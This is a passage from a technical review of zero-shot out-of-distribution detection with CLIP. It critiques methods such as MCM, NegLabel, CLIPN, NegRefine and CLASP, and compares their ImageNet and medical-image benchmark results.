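Proj_S(t_y) is the part of the name's embedding that lies in S. If that part has length 0.8, for example, the squared distance is at least 0.4.

The mathematics is right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the paper draws. CLIP-B/16 embeddings have 512 dimensions, and a dataset the size of ImageNet would normally contain 512 linearly independent image embeddings, which span the whole space. Every name would then lie in S, and the lower bound would be zero. The image embeddings could still cluster in a small part of the space, far from the text, but that is a different claim from the theorem's.

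Even where the bound is positive, the part of a name outside S doesn't change its dot product with an image inside S and only shrinks the cosines for that name. If it shrinks them by the same factor for every name, this is equivalent to raising the temperature. A name can therefore be far from the ideal prototype and still rank images well. Also, the ideal prototype is ideal for telling the known classes apart, which is not quite the same as rejecting unknown ones.

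Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, provide evidence that distance and performance can come apart. They define the gap differently, as the difference g between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. A simple correction moves the two clusters together by subtracting αg from each image and adding αg to each name. Before rescaling the vectors to length one, the new similarity is

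$$(v-\alpha g)\cdot(t_k+\alpha g) = v\cdot t_k + \alpha\,v\cdot g - \alpha\,g\cdot t_k - \alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

Two of the added terms are the same for every name, so they cancel in the softmax. Only −αg·t_k differs between names, and it favours some classes whatever the image shows. On average over ten datasets, a small correction improved CLIP's classification accuracy, but a larger one reduced it even though the gap kept shrinking. In all ten datasets, the classes the formula favours tended to receive more of the predictions. Two methods that reduce the gap through training did not have this problem and kept or improved accuracy. Sato and colleagues studied classification, not OOD detection, but MCM uses the same similarities, so there is little reason to expect closing the gap to improve detection automatically.

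### Moving the prototypes during use

*Respecting Modality Gap* also proposes a remedy that needs no labelled images. The detector starts with the names as prototypes and adjusts them as it receives test images. In the version that uses only known names, it works as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary MCM score of the new image.
2. If the score is below a cutoff β, leave the prototypes alone.
3. Otherwise, treat CLIP's class probabilities for the image as if they were its label, and move the prototypes a small step to fit them better.
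4. Score the image again with the current prototypes.

The steps get smaller as more images pass the cutoff. A third theorem bounds the total excess loss of the moving prototypes over the best fixed ones, which grows no faster than the square root of the number of images. This loss measures agreement with CLIP's own guesses, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the prototypes are correct. The proof also assumes that rescaling vectors to length one never moves them further apart, which is false for vectors shorter than one.

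The ImageNet results in the paper show how much depends on what else the detector receives:

| Detector | Information beyond CLIP and the known names | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | None | 43.93 | 90.82 |
| GL-MCM | None | 35.06 | 90.90 |
| Moving prototypes | Unlabelled test images | 30.48 | 92.13 |
| Moving prototypes with negative labels | Unlabelled test images and 10,000 other names | 12.79 | 97.75 |

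The last row is the paper's main result, but much of its advantage over MCM comes from the negative labels, which are names outside the known classes that OOD images can match instead. The third row is the fairer comparison. There, FPR95 improves substantially and AUROC improves modestly, though on the Places scenes AUROC fell from 90.31% to 88.61%.

The moving prototypes shift from text towards images, in line with the theory, but they also adapt to the test images. Either effect could explain the gain, so it doesn't settle whether the modality gap was the problem. One could separate the two effects by learning the prototypes from one collection of unlabelled photographs and testing them on another.

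### Reading several layers of the encoder

All the detectors so far use the output of the image encoder's last layer. Earlier layers of CLIP-B/16 may retain details that the last one has dropped. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) passed the output of each layer through CLIP's final projection and computed a separate MCM score for it. A single intermediate layer rarely beat the last one, but averaging the scores from a well-chosen set of layers did. On ImageNet, FPR95 fell from 42.27% to 30.70% and AUROC rose from 90.83% to 93.54%. Textures accounted for much of this improvement, with FPR95 falling from 57.34% to 25.51%. On SUN, however, FPR95 rose from 37.41% to 45.58%.

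Choosing the layers is difficult without seeing OOD images. For each candidate set of layers, Meza De la Jara and colleagues compute the average scores of unlabelled known-class images, then choose the set whose scores are most concentrated, meaning their histogram has the lowest entropy. They found that good sets differ between datasets. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) also finds that the most useful depth depends on the type of medical image. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) concludes that no fixed set suits every image and trains a small router to choose layers for each one.

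In *CLASP*, Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues (2026) question the entropy rule. On microscope images of tissue, they found only a weak relationship between the entropy of a set's scores and how well it detects near-OOD images. Their method instead selects layers that add information to the last one. It keeps the cosine between every chosen layer and every prompt, whereas MCM would keep only the best match, and adds 32 numbers that summarise the visual embeddings. It then fits a single Gaussian to these features in unlabelled known-class images and scores a new image by its Mahalanobis distance from the centre.

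Islam and colleagues tested CLASP only on medical images, using two versions of CLIP trained on medical data. The table gives AUROC in per cent. "Visual only" means a Gaussian fitted to visual embeddings without any text.

| OOD images | Model | MCM | Visual only | CLASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue from other domains (near OOD) | UniMedCLIP | 47.25 | 80.48 | 87.54 |
| Tissue from other domains (near OOD) | BioMedCLIP | 40.08 | 72.97 | 70.63 |
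| Chest X-rays with other findings | UniMedCLIP | 54.18 | 62.00 | 65.40 |
| Chest X-rays with other findings | BioMedCLIP | 57.05 | 53.16 | 56.75 |

The first row is the most impressive result, and it depends a good deal on the choice of layers. CLASP selected layers 3, 8 and 12. With a different ranking rule, the same procedure selected only layers 11 and 12, and AUROC was 78.70%. Keeping all the cosines also helped, since AUROC was 79.75% with only the highest cosine from each layer.

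The comparison with MCM in that row is less informative. The tissue benchmark has only one known class, which the prompts describe in ten synonymous ways, so MCM's softmax only compares synonyms. The "other domains" also differ partly in how laboratories acquired the images. This benchmark counts rejecting an image because of its scanner as a success, although under covariate shift that is an error. The X-ray test is closer to the task of recognising unlisted classes, because the known images show normal lungs or pneumonia and the OOD images show other conditions. CLASP gains much less there, and with BioMedCLIP it does no better than MCM. CLASP separated healthy brain scans from scans with tumours almost perfectly, but the two groups came from different datasets, so it may have detected differences in how the scans were made.

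Unlike MCM, CLASP also needs a set of known-class images, 1,815 for the tissue benchmark. The images need no labels, but CLASP uses them to choose its layers and fit its Gaussian, so replacing them can change every score. When Islam and colleagues refitted CLASP ten times with about 80% of these images, it chose the original layers only half the time, though AUROC stayed close to 86.7%. Those subsets all came from the same source, so the test provides little evidence of what would happen with images from another hospital.

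## Scoring an image against names outside the known classes

MCM uses only the names of the known classes. If these are "dog", "cat" and "car", it rejects a photo of a boat because none of them matches the photo much better than the others. It does not compare the photo with a name that fits better, such as "boat". Later detectors add negative labels, which are names from outside the known classes. It is hard to find names that match OOD images but not images of the known classes, because nobody knows in advance what the OOD images will show.

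### Why extra names help

Suppose the user of the dog, cat and car detector adds the negative labels "ship" and "canoe". The score is now the share of the softmax probability that goes to the K known names, out of all K known names and M negative labels:

$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k(x)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{\tilde s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

Here s_k is the cosine with a known name, and s̃_j is the cosine with a negative label. The example again uses invented cosines.

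| Photo | "dog" | "cat" | "car" | "ship" | "canoe" | Known share at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.9998 |
| Boat | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

The dog photo's score stays near 1 because neither new name matches the photo nearly as well as "dog" does. The boat photo's score is 0.06, compared with 0.58 for MCM at the same temperature, because "ship" and "canoe" take most of the probability.

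Summing over the known names also solves the problem that near-duplicates cause for MCM at low temperatures. If "dog" and "puppy" are both known, they split the probability, but their sum stays the same. However, a near-duplicate among the negative labels can lower the score of a known image. If "puppy" is a negative label with a cosine of 0.28 to the dog photo, the photo's score falls to 0.50.

This score works less well at temperature 1, MCM's usual setting. The dog and boat photos would get similar scores, 0.609 and 0.592, because the formula then mostly compares the average cosine of the known names with that of the negative labels. With 1,000 known names, one good match barely changes the average.

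### The true names as a yardstick

The best negative labels are the true names of the unknown classes. Fort and colleagues tested CLIP-B/32 with the known names alone and with these names added. With CIFAR-100 as known and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the added names raised AUROC from 69.49% to 94.68% (the paper's introduction gives 94.8%). With the roles reversed, AUROC rose from 89.17% to 94.68%. The final AUROC is the same in both cases because the softmax covers the same 110 names, so reversing the roles only turns each score S into 1 − S. For photographs of house numbers, adding the single word "number" raised AUROC from 93.05% to 99.67%.

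*Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used the true names of the unknown classes to estimate how much other methods could improve. With ImageNet as the known classes and CLIP-B/16 as the model, using the true names cut FPR95 from MCM's 44.71% to 13.24% on Places and from 57.85% to 24.29% on textures.

True names helped less with bird species. When Cao and colleagues treated half the species in a bird dataset as known and the other half as OOD, FPR95 was still 61.23% even when they supplied every name. A correct name helps little if CLIP doesn't place it close to pictures of the bird.

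### Guessing names from each image

ZOC generates new candidate names for each image, so it doesn't need the true ones. Esmaeilpour and colleagues attach a text decoder to CLIP's image encoder and train it on COCO captions. The decoder then generates a description of each test image. A single caption contains too few different words, so ZOC pools the 35 most probable words at each position. CLIP then compares the image with the known names and the pooled words together. ZOC's score is the total probability of the pooled words, which is one minus the known share above, so a high score indicates that the image is OOD.

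ZOC can detect an unknown class even if the generated words don't include its name. In the ZOC paper's boat example, "boat" is missing from the generated words, but other generated words fit the picture better than any known name does. On five small benchmarks built from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, ZOC averaged an AUROC of 91.0%, against 87.3% for CLIP's ordinary maximum softmax probability. A detector that Esmaeilpour and colleagues fine-tuned from CLIP on labelled images of the known classes averaged 89.9%, though it beat ZOC on CIFAR-100.

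This approach can fail because the decoder also describes known images. In one of the paper's error cases, "espresso" was a known class, but the decoder produced "coffee" for a photo of an espresso, which led ZOC to reject the photo. ZOC made the opposite error with guacamole, an unknown class, which it accepted when the known name "frying pan" outweighed the generated words.

ZOC did not scale well to longer lists of known classes. In a later comparison with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, its AUROC was 81.79%, about nine points below MCM's (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*).

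### Choosing names from a dictionary

Jiang and colleagues' own method, NegLabel, chooses one fixed set of negative labels before it sees any test image. The candidates are the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large lexical database of English. For each candidate c, NegLabel computes the cosine between its text embedding and that of every known name, then takes the 95th percentile of these K values:

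$$r(c)=\mathrm{percentile}_{95}\{\cos(t_c,t_1),\dots,\cos(t_c,t_K)\}$$

It keeps the 10,000 candidates with the lowest r. It compares the candidates with the names of the known classes because a zero-shot detector has no images of those classes.

Using a percentile instead of the maximum stops one unusual known name from ruling out many useful candidates. But the rule also ignores a candidate's closest matches. With 1,000 known names, about 50 can be closer to the candidate than r indicates. "African daisy" can pass even though "daisy" is a known class, because one very high cosine among 1,000 hardly changes the 95th percentile.

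NegLabel reduces the damage from such labels by dividing the 10,000 negative labels into 100 groups. It computes the known share separately for each group, using all the known names each time, and averages the 100 results. Suppose one bad negative label has a cosine of 0.30 with the dog photo and the others match the photo very poorly. In a single pool, the photo's score would drop to about 0.12. With groups, only one of the 100 scores drops, so the average stays at about 0.99. Averaging would also keep the score high for an OOD image that matched only one negative label, so the method relies on OOD images matching labels in many groups.

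An ablation on ImageNet with CLIP-B/16 separates these steps:

| Negative labels | Groups | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | – | 90.82 | 43.93 |
| 10,000 random words | No | 91.95 | 34.82 |
| 10,000 selected words | No | 93.76 | 28.19 |
| 10,000 selected words | Yes | 94.21 | 25.40 |

About half of the total reduction in FPR95 therefore came with words picked at random, although the first step in the table also changes the formula and the temperature. Jiang and colleagues also tested eight detectors that used the same CLIP architecture but were fitted to ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. The best had an FPR95 of 37.93%, which is higher than the rate with a good list of words on this benchmark.

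The gains were uneven. FPR95 on iNaturalist fell from 32.20% to 1.91%, probably because WordNet contains many names of plants and animals. On textures it fell only from 58.50% to 43.56%.

### How many negative labels are useful?

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of a long list with a simplified model. Suppose that each negative label counts as a match for a known image with probability p₁ and for an OOD image with a higher probability p₂, independently of the other labels. The detector counts the matches and rejects images with too many. The count has a binomial distribution, which is close to normal when M is large. If the threshold accepts 95% of known images, the share of OOD images accepted is then

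$$\mathrm{FPR95}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}-\sqrt{M}\,(p_2-p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Since p₂ is larger than p₁, FPR95 falls towards zero as M grows. A larger gap between p₁ and p₂ also lowers it, which is the reason for choosing names far from the known ones.

The model greatly underestimates FPR95 for long lists. With p₁ = 1% and p₂ = 2%, for example, it predicts an FPR95 of 14% for 1,000 labels and about one in a billion for 10,000, but the measured values on ImageNet were 36.14% and 25.40%. The most likely cause is the independence assumption. An image that matches "canoe" will probably also match "kayak" and "rowboat", so the second and third matches add little information.

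Detection eventually worsens with longer lists, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. FPR95 rose to 26.56% with 20,000 labels and 31.67% with 50,000. NegLabel takes the names most distant from the known classes first, so lengthening the list adds names closer to those classes, and p₁ approaches p₂.

### Asking a language model for names

Cao and colleagues get their negative labels from a language model, GPT-3.5, in a method called EOE. It needs only the known names and uses one of three prompts, depending on the kind of OOD image the user expects:

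- **Far OOD:** group the known classes into broad categories, then list classes that look like those categories but have no direct relation to them.
- **Near OOD:** for each known class, list a few classes that look similar but belong to a different domain.
- **Fine-grained:** list other members of the same category, such as bird species missing from the known list.

The score is the highest probability among the known names minus a quarter of the highest probability among the negative labels. Both probabilities come from the same softmax at temperature 1.

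EOE prompts a language model for names of classes that look like the known ones, whereas NegLabel selects names that are distant from the known classes. Names of similar-looking classes can catch OOD images near the boundary of the known classes. In one example, the language model was given ten ImageNet classes and suggested "submarine". Photos of steam locomotives, which were OOD, matched that name better than any known one. When Cao and colleagues asked for unrelated or dissimilar classes instead, detection got worse on this task.

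On ImageNet with CLIP-B/16, EOE lowered average FPR95 from 42.77% to 30.09% and raised AUROC from 90.77% to 92.96%. On textures, FPR95 barely changed, at 57.53%, whereas using the true texture names would have reduced it to 24.29%. A prompt for things that resemble animals and household objects is unlikely to produce texture names such as "striped" or "woven".

The results on fine-grained tasks were less convincing. EOE's average AUROC was 81.82%, well above MCM's 78.21%, but using the highest cosine similarity to a known class name as the score gave 81.77%. The choice of prompt also assumes some knowledge of the OOD images, though EOE still beat MCM in most cases when Cao and colleagues used the far-OOD prompt for every task.

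### Negating the known names

Another option is to use each known name twice, once as it is and once negated. A photo of a boat should match "a photo without a dog" better than "a photo of a dog". CLIP itself can't make this comparison reliably. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* that dog photos were about equally similar to both kinds of description.

CLIPN therefore adds a second text encoder, which starts as a copy of CLIP's text encoder, to handle negated descriptions. Wang and colleagues train it on CC-3M while keeping the original encoders fixed. One loss trains the new encoder to match an image with the negations of other images' captions but not with the negation of its own. The other increases the distance between the embeddings of each caption and its negation. The negating words are learnable vectors, which generally worked better than handwritten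 phrases such as "a photo without".

With t_k^no for the embedding of the negated name, CLIPN first computes the probability that the negation fits the image better than the name does:

$$p_k^{\text{no}}=\frac{e^{v\cdot t_k^{\text{no}}/\tau}}{e^{v\cdot t_k/\tau}+e^{v\cdot t_k^{\text{no}}/\tau}}$$

It then averages these values, weighting each class by its ordinary softmax probability p_k:

$$p_{\text{unknown}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,p_k^{\text{no}}$$

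The detector rejects the image if p_unknown is larger than every p_k, so it doesn't need a separate threshold. For the boat photo, the ordinary probabilities of "dog", "cat" and "car" are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21 at temperature 0.01. If the probabilities of their negations were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, p_unknown would be 0.88 and the detector would reject the photo. A simpler rule, which checks only the negation of the best-matching name, did worse on ImageNet, with an AUROC of 86.35% against 93.10%.

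Wang and colleagues compare CLIPN's 93.10% with 90.76% for MCM, but the comparison is not quite fair. They built CLIPN on OpenCLIP, pretrained on LAION's two billion pairs, and copied MCM's result from a paper that used OpenAI's CLIP. Scoring by the highest cosine gave an AUROC of 88.82% in their tests with OpenCLIP, but only 83.59% in Cao and colleagues' tests with OpenAI's CLIP. Some of CLIPN's advantage may therefore come from OpenCLIP rather than from the negated names.

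### Replacing words with prototypes

CLIPN can also use negative labels. In *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure*, Ding and Pang (2024) add them to the denominator of CLIPN's ordinary softmax, which lowers the probabilities of the known names when an image fits a negative label. They start with 11,508 nouns and remove any that name a known class or a class in the OOD test sets. Removing the OOD test classes makes the test stricter, because the detector never receives the correct name for an OOD image.

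Adding the raw nouns lowered CLIPN's AUROC from 93.10% to 91.82%. Jiang and colleagues found that random words helped, but they started from MCM, which was weaker than CLIPN, and reached a similar AUROC of about 92%.

Ding and Pang improve the list by grouping the nouns' embeddings into 500 clusters, averaging each cluster, and keeping only the 50 averages furthest from the known names. Neither clustering nor selection was enough alone, but together they raised AUROC to 94.23% and lowered FPR95 to 26.51%, compared with 31.10% for CLIPN.

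The last step fills the gap between the distant prototypes and the known classes. Ding and Pang choose 150 known names at the edges of clusters of known names and mix each with its nearest outlier prototype:

$$\tilde o=(1-\alpha)\,o+\alpha\,t_k,\qquad 0<\alpha<0.5$$

The resulting points in the embedding space need not correspond to any word. Adding them lowered FPR95 further, to 24.12%, with an AUROC of 94.51%. The final detector uses 200 outlier prototypes, compared with NegLabel's 10,000 words, but it also needs CLIPN's extra encoder.

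### Removing bad labels and combining good ones

*NegRefine* (2025) starts from the negative labels of CSP, a successor to NegLabel that adds phrases made from an adjective and a general noun such as "creature" or "item". It uses a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to remove proper nouns and subcategories of known classes, because both often match known images. For example, CLIP can match the proper noun "Costa Rica" to an ordinary beach. "African daisy" is one of the subcategories. To limit the number of queries to the model, NegRefine checks each label against only the ten closest known names. The filter removed 1,749 proper nouns and 307 subcategories, about 24% of the list.

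Filtering can't help when a picture really does show both a known class and something else. In one ImageNet photo of a bee on a flower, the cosine is 0.302 for "bee" and 0.319 for the negative label "tickseed sunflower". For the combined text "bee and tickseed sunflower" it rises to 0.344, which suggests that the bee belongs in the description. *NegRefine* turns this rise into a second score:

$$S_{\text{MM}}(x)=\max_{i,j}\frac{e^{\cos(v,t_{ij})/\tau}}{e^{\cos(v,t_{ij})/\tau}+e^{\cos(v,\tilde t_j)/\tau}}$$

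Here t_ij is the embedding of "known name i and negative label j", and t̃_j is the embedding of negative label j alone. The method tries all 25 combinations of the top five known names and the top five negative labels. It adds twice this score to NegLabel's score. For the bee photo, the combination above gives 0.92 at temperature 0.01.

In *NegRefine*'s OOD example, the combined text's cosine with the image was 0.0158 higher than the negative label's, which is enough for a second score of 0.83. The combined text was supposed to fit an OOD image no better than the negative label alone, but longer descriptions may fit many images slightly better, whether or not the known object is present. The second score still helps because the increase tends to be larger for known images. In the paper's tests, the filter alone reduced average FPR95 from 34.47% to 31.88%, the second score alone reduced it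 to 31.70%, and both together reduced it to 30.12%.

### Names from multimodal language models

A text-only language model suggests negative labels without seeing any images. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents MM-OOD, which instead uses LLaVA-1.5, a language model that also accepts images. MM-OOD keeps EOE's score and changes only the source of the labels.

For near OOD, the method averages the CLIP embeddings of each known class's images and picks the image closest to that average. LLaVA receives this image with the class name and suggests classes that look similar. On small subsets of ImageNet, this lowered average FPR95 to 4.51%, compared with 6.69% for EOE and 7.39% for MCM. But the method isn't zero-shot in the usual sense, because it requires images sorted by known class. Different source images could lead to different names and therefore different scores.

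For far OOD, Xu and colleagues found that showing LLaVA a known image produced names too close to the known classes. They therefore use a longer procedure without known images:

1. GPT-4 groups the known classes into broad categories.
2. LLaVA suggests an outlier class for them from text alone.
3. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes a picture of the suggested class.
4. LLaVA receives the picture and the earlier text, and gives the final name.

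There is little evidence that the generated pictures help. On a bird dataset, the full procedure had an average FPR95 of 3.90%, compared with 4.30% for random WordNet words. With the ImageNet classes as the known classes, it reached an AUROC of 83.83%, compared with 83.56% for EOE using the same language model. Both are far below the 92.96% that Cao and colleagues reported for EOE with GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues don't report an MCM result for ImageNet in their own setup, so it isn't clear whether using the generated names worked better than using none.

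### Comparing the methods on ImageNet

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the test images vary. The older OOD sets also contain many mislabeled images. A manual check of 400 images per dataset, which *NegRefine* cites, found that 59.5% of the Places images and 25.6% of the texture images showed an ImageNet class. *NegRefine* found the same problem in 26.2% of SUN images. A detector that correctly accepts such an image is scored as wrong.

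The table therefore uses *NegRefine*'s results on four cleaner sets: iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, a collection of manually checked images from older datasets, and NINCO, which was built to contain no ImageNet classes. ImageNet-1K supplies the known classes, and every detector uses a ViT-B/16 image encoder.

| Detector | Names beyond the known classes | Average AUROC (%) | Average FPR95 (%) | FPR95 on NINCO (%) |
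|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOC | Words generated for each image | 75.24 | 80.19 | 78.67 |
| MCM | None | 86.04 | 52.59 | 79.33 |
| GL-MCM | None | 87.54 | 44.46 | 74.40 |
| CLIPN | Negated known names only | 88.61 | 39.39 | 66.51 |
| NegLabel | Dictionary words | 89.33 | 35.11 | 68.70 |
| CSP | Dictionary words and phrases | 89.97 | 34.47 | 68.65 |
| *NegRefine* | CSP's list after filtering | 91.79 | 30.12 | 61.96 |

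Negative labels clearly improve on MCM, but their averages depend heavily on iNaturalist, where NegLabel's FPR95 is 1.91%, compared with 19.11% for CLIPN. On NINCO, CLIPN does slightly better than NegLabel without using any extra class names. Even NegRefine accepts about 62% of NINCO's OOD images when its threshold is set to accept 95% of images from the known classes.

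## Why changing the source data leaves the score unchanged

MCM, NegLabel and ZOC use no example photographs of the known classes, so replacing or mislabelling such photographs can't change their scores. This follows from how the detectors compute the score, so it doesn't need an experiment. Experiments show how much worse ordinary detectors perform under the same changes, and that an unchanged score can still be poor.

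### The argument step by step

1. The score of an image x depends only on the image, the list of names 𝒴 (including any negative labels) and the pretrained model θ (including fixed settings such as the temperature). We can write it as S(x) = f(x; 𝒴, θ).
2. The source images do not appear in this formula, and neither do their labels.
3. Any two source datasets D and D′ therefore give the same score, S_D(x) = S_D′(x), for every image x.
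4. AUROC depends only on the scores of the target images. If the target data also stay fixed, those scores are the same as before, so AUROC is the same too.

Step 3 means that every image's score stays the same, not just the average score. Each image's predicted class also stays the same, because it depends on the same similarities.

ZOC is the least obvious case because it includes a trained part, the text decoder. But Esmaeilpour and colleagues train the decoder only on COCO captions, so swapping one set of labelled shop photographs for another does not change the detector. A different caption dataset would change the decoder and the scores, but that would change the pretrained model, not the source data.

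Replacing the source dataset leaves the score unchanged even if CLIP's pretraining data included the source photographs, because CLIP's weights were already fixed. The score also stays the same for detectors that update themselves during use, provided they receive the same target images in the same order, because they learn from those images and not from the source data.

The argument doesn't cover every method described so far. CLASP fits a Gaussian to known-class images, and the near-OOD version of MM-OOD shows a known-class image to a language model, so step 2 doesn't hold for either. The argument also requires the class names to stay the same. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues rename the ImageNet class "vault" to "vaulted or arched ceiling", and they warn that such choices noticeably affect zero-shot performance. And if the user sets the threshold with source images, changing those images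 can change the decisions even when the scores stay the same.

### How source data enter a trained detector

An ordinary classifier has weights w that training fits to the source data:

$$\hat w(D) = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D} \ell(w; x_i, y_i)$$

Here ℓ is the loss on one labelled image. The detector's score is then S(x) = max_k p_k(x; ŵ(D)), which depends on D through the weights ŵ(D), so a different dataset generally gives different scores.

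A simplified detector with invented numbers shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose each image has a single feature, with a value of 1 for offices, 3 for factories and −0.5 for a mountain. The detector represents the class "workplace" by the average feature value of its source images, and an image scores higher the closer its value is to that average.

| What represents "workplace" | Its position | Distance to a factory | Distance to the mountain |
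|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 90% offices, 10% factories | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Average of 50% offices, 50% factories | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| The name, with either source | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

The detector wrongly ranks the mountain above the factory with the first source dataset, but ranks them correctly with the second. Using the name gives the same ranking with both datasets.

The embedding of "workplace" is well placed in this example, but that isn't guaranteed. If web captions used the word mostly for offices, its embedding might be at 1.1. The factory would then be 1.9 away and the mountain 1.6, so the zero-shot detector would wrongly treat the mountain as the closer match, whichever source dataset was used.

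### Mislabelling the source images

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran a test that changes only the source data. CIFAR-100-N contains the same training images as CIFAR-100, but crowdworkers labelled them and got about 40% of the labels wrong. The class names and the 9,000 correctly labelled test images stay the same.

The experiment compared three classifiers: a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on the source images, zero-shot CLIP-B/16, and a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings while the encoder stays fixed. The detection score for all three was the maximum softmax probability. Each cell in the table gives the result with clean labels, then with noisy ones.

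| Measure (%) | ResNet-18 | Linear probe | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known classes | 83.30 → 62.22 | 79.98 → 71.21 | 66.50 → 66.50 |
| AUROC, near OOD (CIFAR-10) | 83.16 → 71.56 | 79.90 → 74.55 | 73.99 → 73.99 |
| AUROC, far OOD (house numbers) | 81.25 → 81.35 | 93.30 → 92.79 | 82.19 → 82.19 |

The zero-shot column is consistent with the argument but isn't independent evidence for it, because the same calculation on the same images has to give the same result. The other two columns are more informative because they show how much the labels can hurt performance. ResNet-18 lost 21 points of accuracy and almost 12 points of near-OOD AUROC.

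The linear probe lost much less. It uses the same image encoder as zero-shot CLIP, and the noisy labels can affect only its final layer. For 1,000 classes, that layer has about 0.5 million parameters, compared with 11.7 million in all of ResNet-18, so the probe probably has less capacity to memorise wrong labels.

Even with 40% of its training labels wrong, the probe beat zero-shot CLIP on all three measures, so training on the noisy data was still better in this test than not using it. Zero-shot CLIP overtook ResNet-18 in accuracy and near-OOD detection, but only because ResNet-18 got worse.

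A stable AUROC is weak evidence that a detector does not depend on the source data. ResNet-18's far-OOD AUROC barely changed with noisy training labels, even though those labels changed its weights.

### Changing the mix of indoor scenes

Chaudhari and colleagues tested a different kind of shift on the indoor scenes of SUN397. Each known class, such as shopping, contains eight narrower types, such as bakeries and banquet halls. They created background shift by giving the source and the target different proportions of these types. The labels stayed correct, and the detectors never received the names of the narrower types.

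The unknown classes were three groups of natural outdoor scenes: water, ice and snow; mountains, hills and deserts; and forests and fields. Unknown images made up about 7% of the target. The researchers repeated each test with five random splits, for 15 runs per detector.

The table gives average AUROC without and then with background shift. ARPL and CAC learn only from the source images, while the last five detectors also use unlabelled target images.

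| Detector | Uses images from | ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 (%) | CLIP image encoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOC | Neither | – | 82 → 82 |
| ARPL | Source | 84 → 71 | – |
| CAC | Source | 88 → 80 | 99 → 98 |
| PULSE | Source and target | 82 → 73 | 98 → 96 |
| uPU | Source and target | 99 → 76 | 100 → 95 |
| Domain discriminator | Source and target | 100 → 91 | 100 → 96 |
| BODA | Source and target | 87 → 86 | 88 → 84 |
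| CoLOR | Source and target | 100 → 98 | 100 → 99 |

The detectors use different encoders, so the change within a cell is more informative than a comparison between cells. ZOC uses CLIP-B/32, while the other detectors in the last column use the larger CLIP-L/14. The figures in the table come from the paper's detailed results. Its summary comparison lists uPU at 100% without shift and 76% with it, but the first figure matches the result with the CLIP encoder and the second the result with ResNet-50. With ResNet-50 in both cases, uPU falls from 99% to 76%.

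The domain discriminator shows why the mix of scenes matters so much. It learns to tell source images from target images, on the theory that an image that could only have come from the target must be new. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its score would be the logarithm of P_T(x)/P_S(x). For a known-class image, this ratio is

$$\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)} = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{P_{T,\text{known}}(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

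where α is the share of unknown images. Without background shift, the fraction on the right is 1, so every known image has a ratio of 0.93 when α is 7%. An outdoor scene never occurs in the source, so its ratio is infinite, and the two kinds of image are easy to separate.

Now suppose factories make up 2% of the source but 40% of the known images in the target. Their ratio is 0.93 × 0.40/0.02, or 18.6. This is finite, so with unlimited data the detector would still rank factories correctly. But with only a handful of source factories, a model has difficulty learning to distinguish scenes that are rare in the source from scenes that are absent from it, so the detector may treat factories as new. The source distribution P_S appears in the definition of this score but not in ZOC's.

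Background shift hurt the trained detectors less when they used CLIP's image encoder. uPU fell by 5 points instead of 23. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's richer and more robust features. A pretrained encoder can therefore make a detector much less sensitive to the source data, though not independent of it.

A similar test on CIFAR-100 used broad groups such as fishes and flowers as known classes and single classes such as rockets and streetcars as unknown. ZOC's AUROC was 95% with and without background shift. The shift lowered the domain discriminator's AUROC from 76% to 70% and uPU's from 73% to 67%. CAC stayed at 69%, although it trains on the source images. On SUN397, an ordinary softmax baseline trained on the source fell by only one or two points, but its score was below 60% even without the shift, so it had little room to fall.

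### The target images changed too

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that shift between the source and target data doesn't affect ZOC because ZOC uses neither for training. They are right that it uses neither, but their experiment doesn't isolate a change in the source. They create background shift by dividing one pool of known-class images into a source part and a target part, so dividing the pool differently changes both.

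ZOC's other results confirm that its test images differed between the two conditions. On SUN397, it named 62% of the known images correctly with background shift and 59% without. Picking the best-matching name involves no randomness or source data, so identical images would have given identical accuracy. The variation between runs is further evidence, since accuracy varied by about 5 points with background shift, where each run has its own random mix of scenes, but barely varied without it.

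The effect of such a change is easy to calculate. Let π_g be the share of scene type g among the known images in the target, and A_g the probability that an image of that type scores above a random OOD image. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_g \pi_g A_g$$

Suppose A_g is 90% for bakeries and 70% for banquet halls. With equal numbers of each, AUROC is 80%. If the target becomes 80% bakeries, AUROC rises to 86%, although every image's score stays the same.

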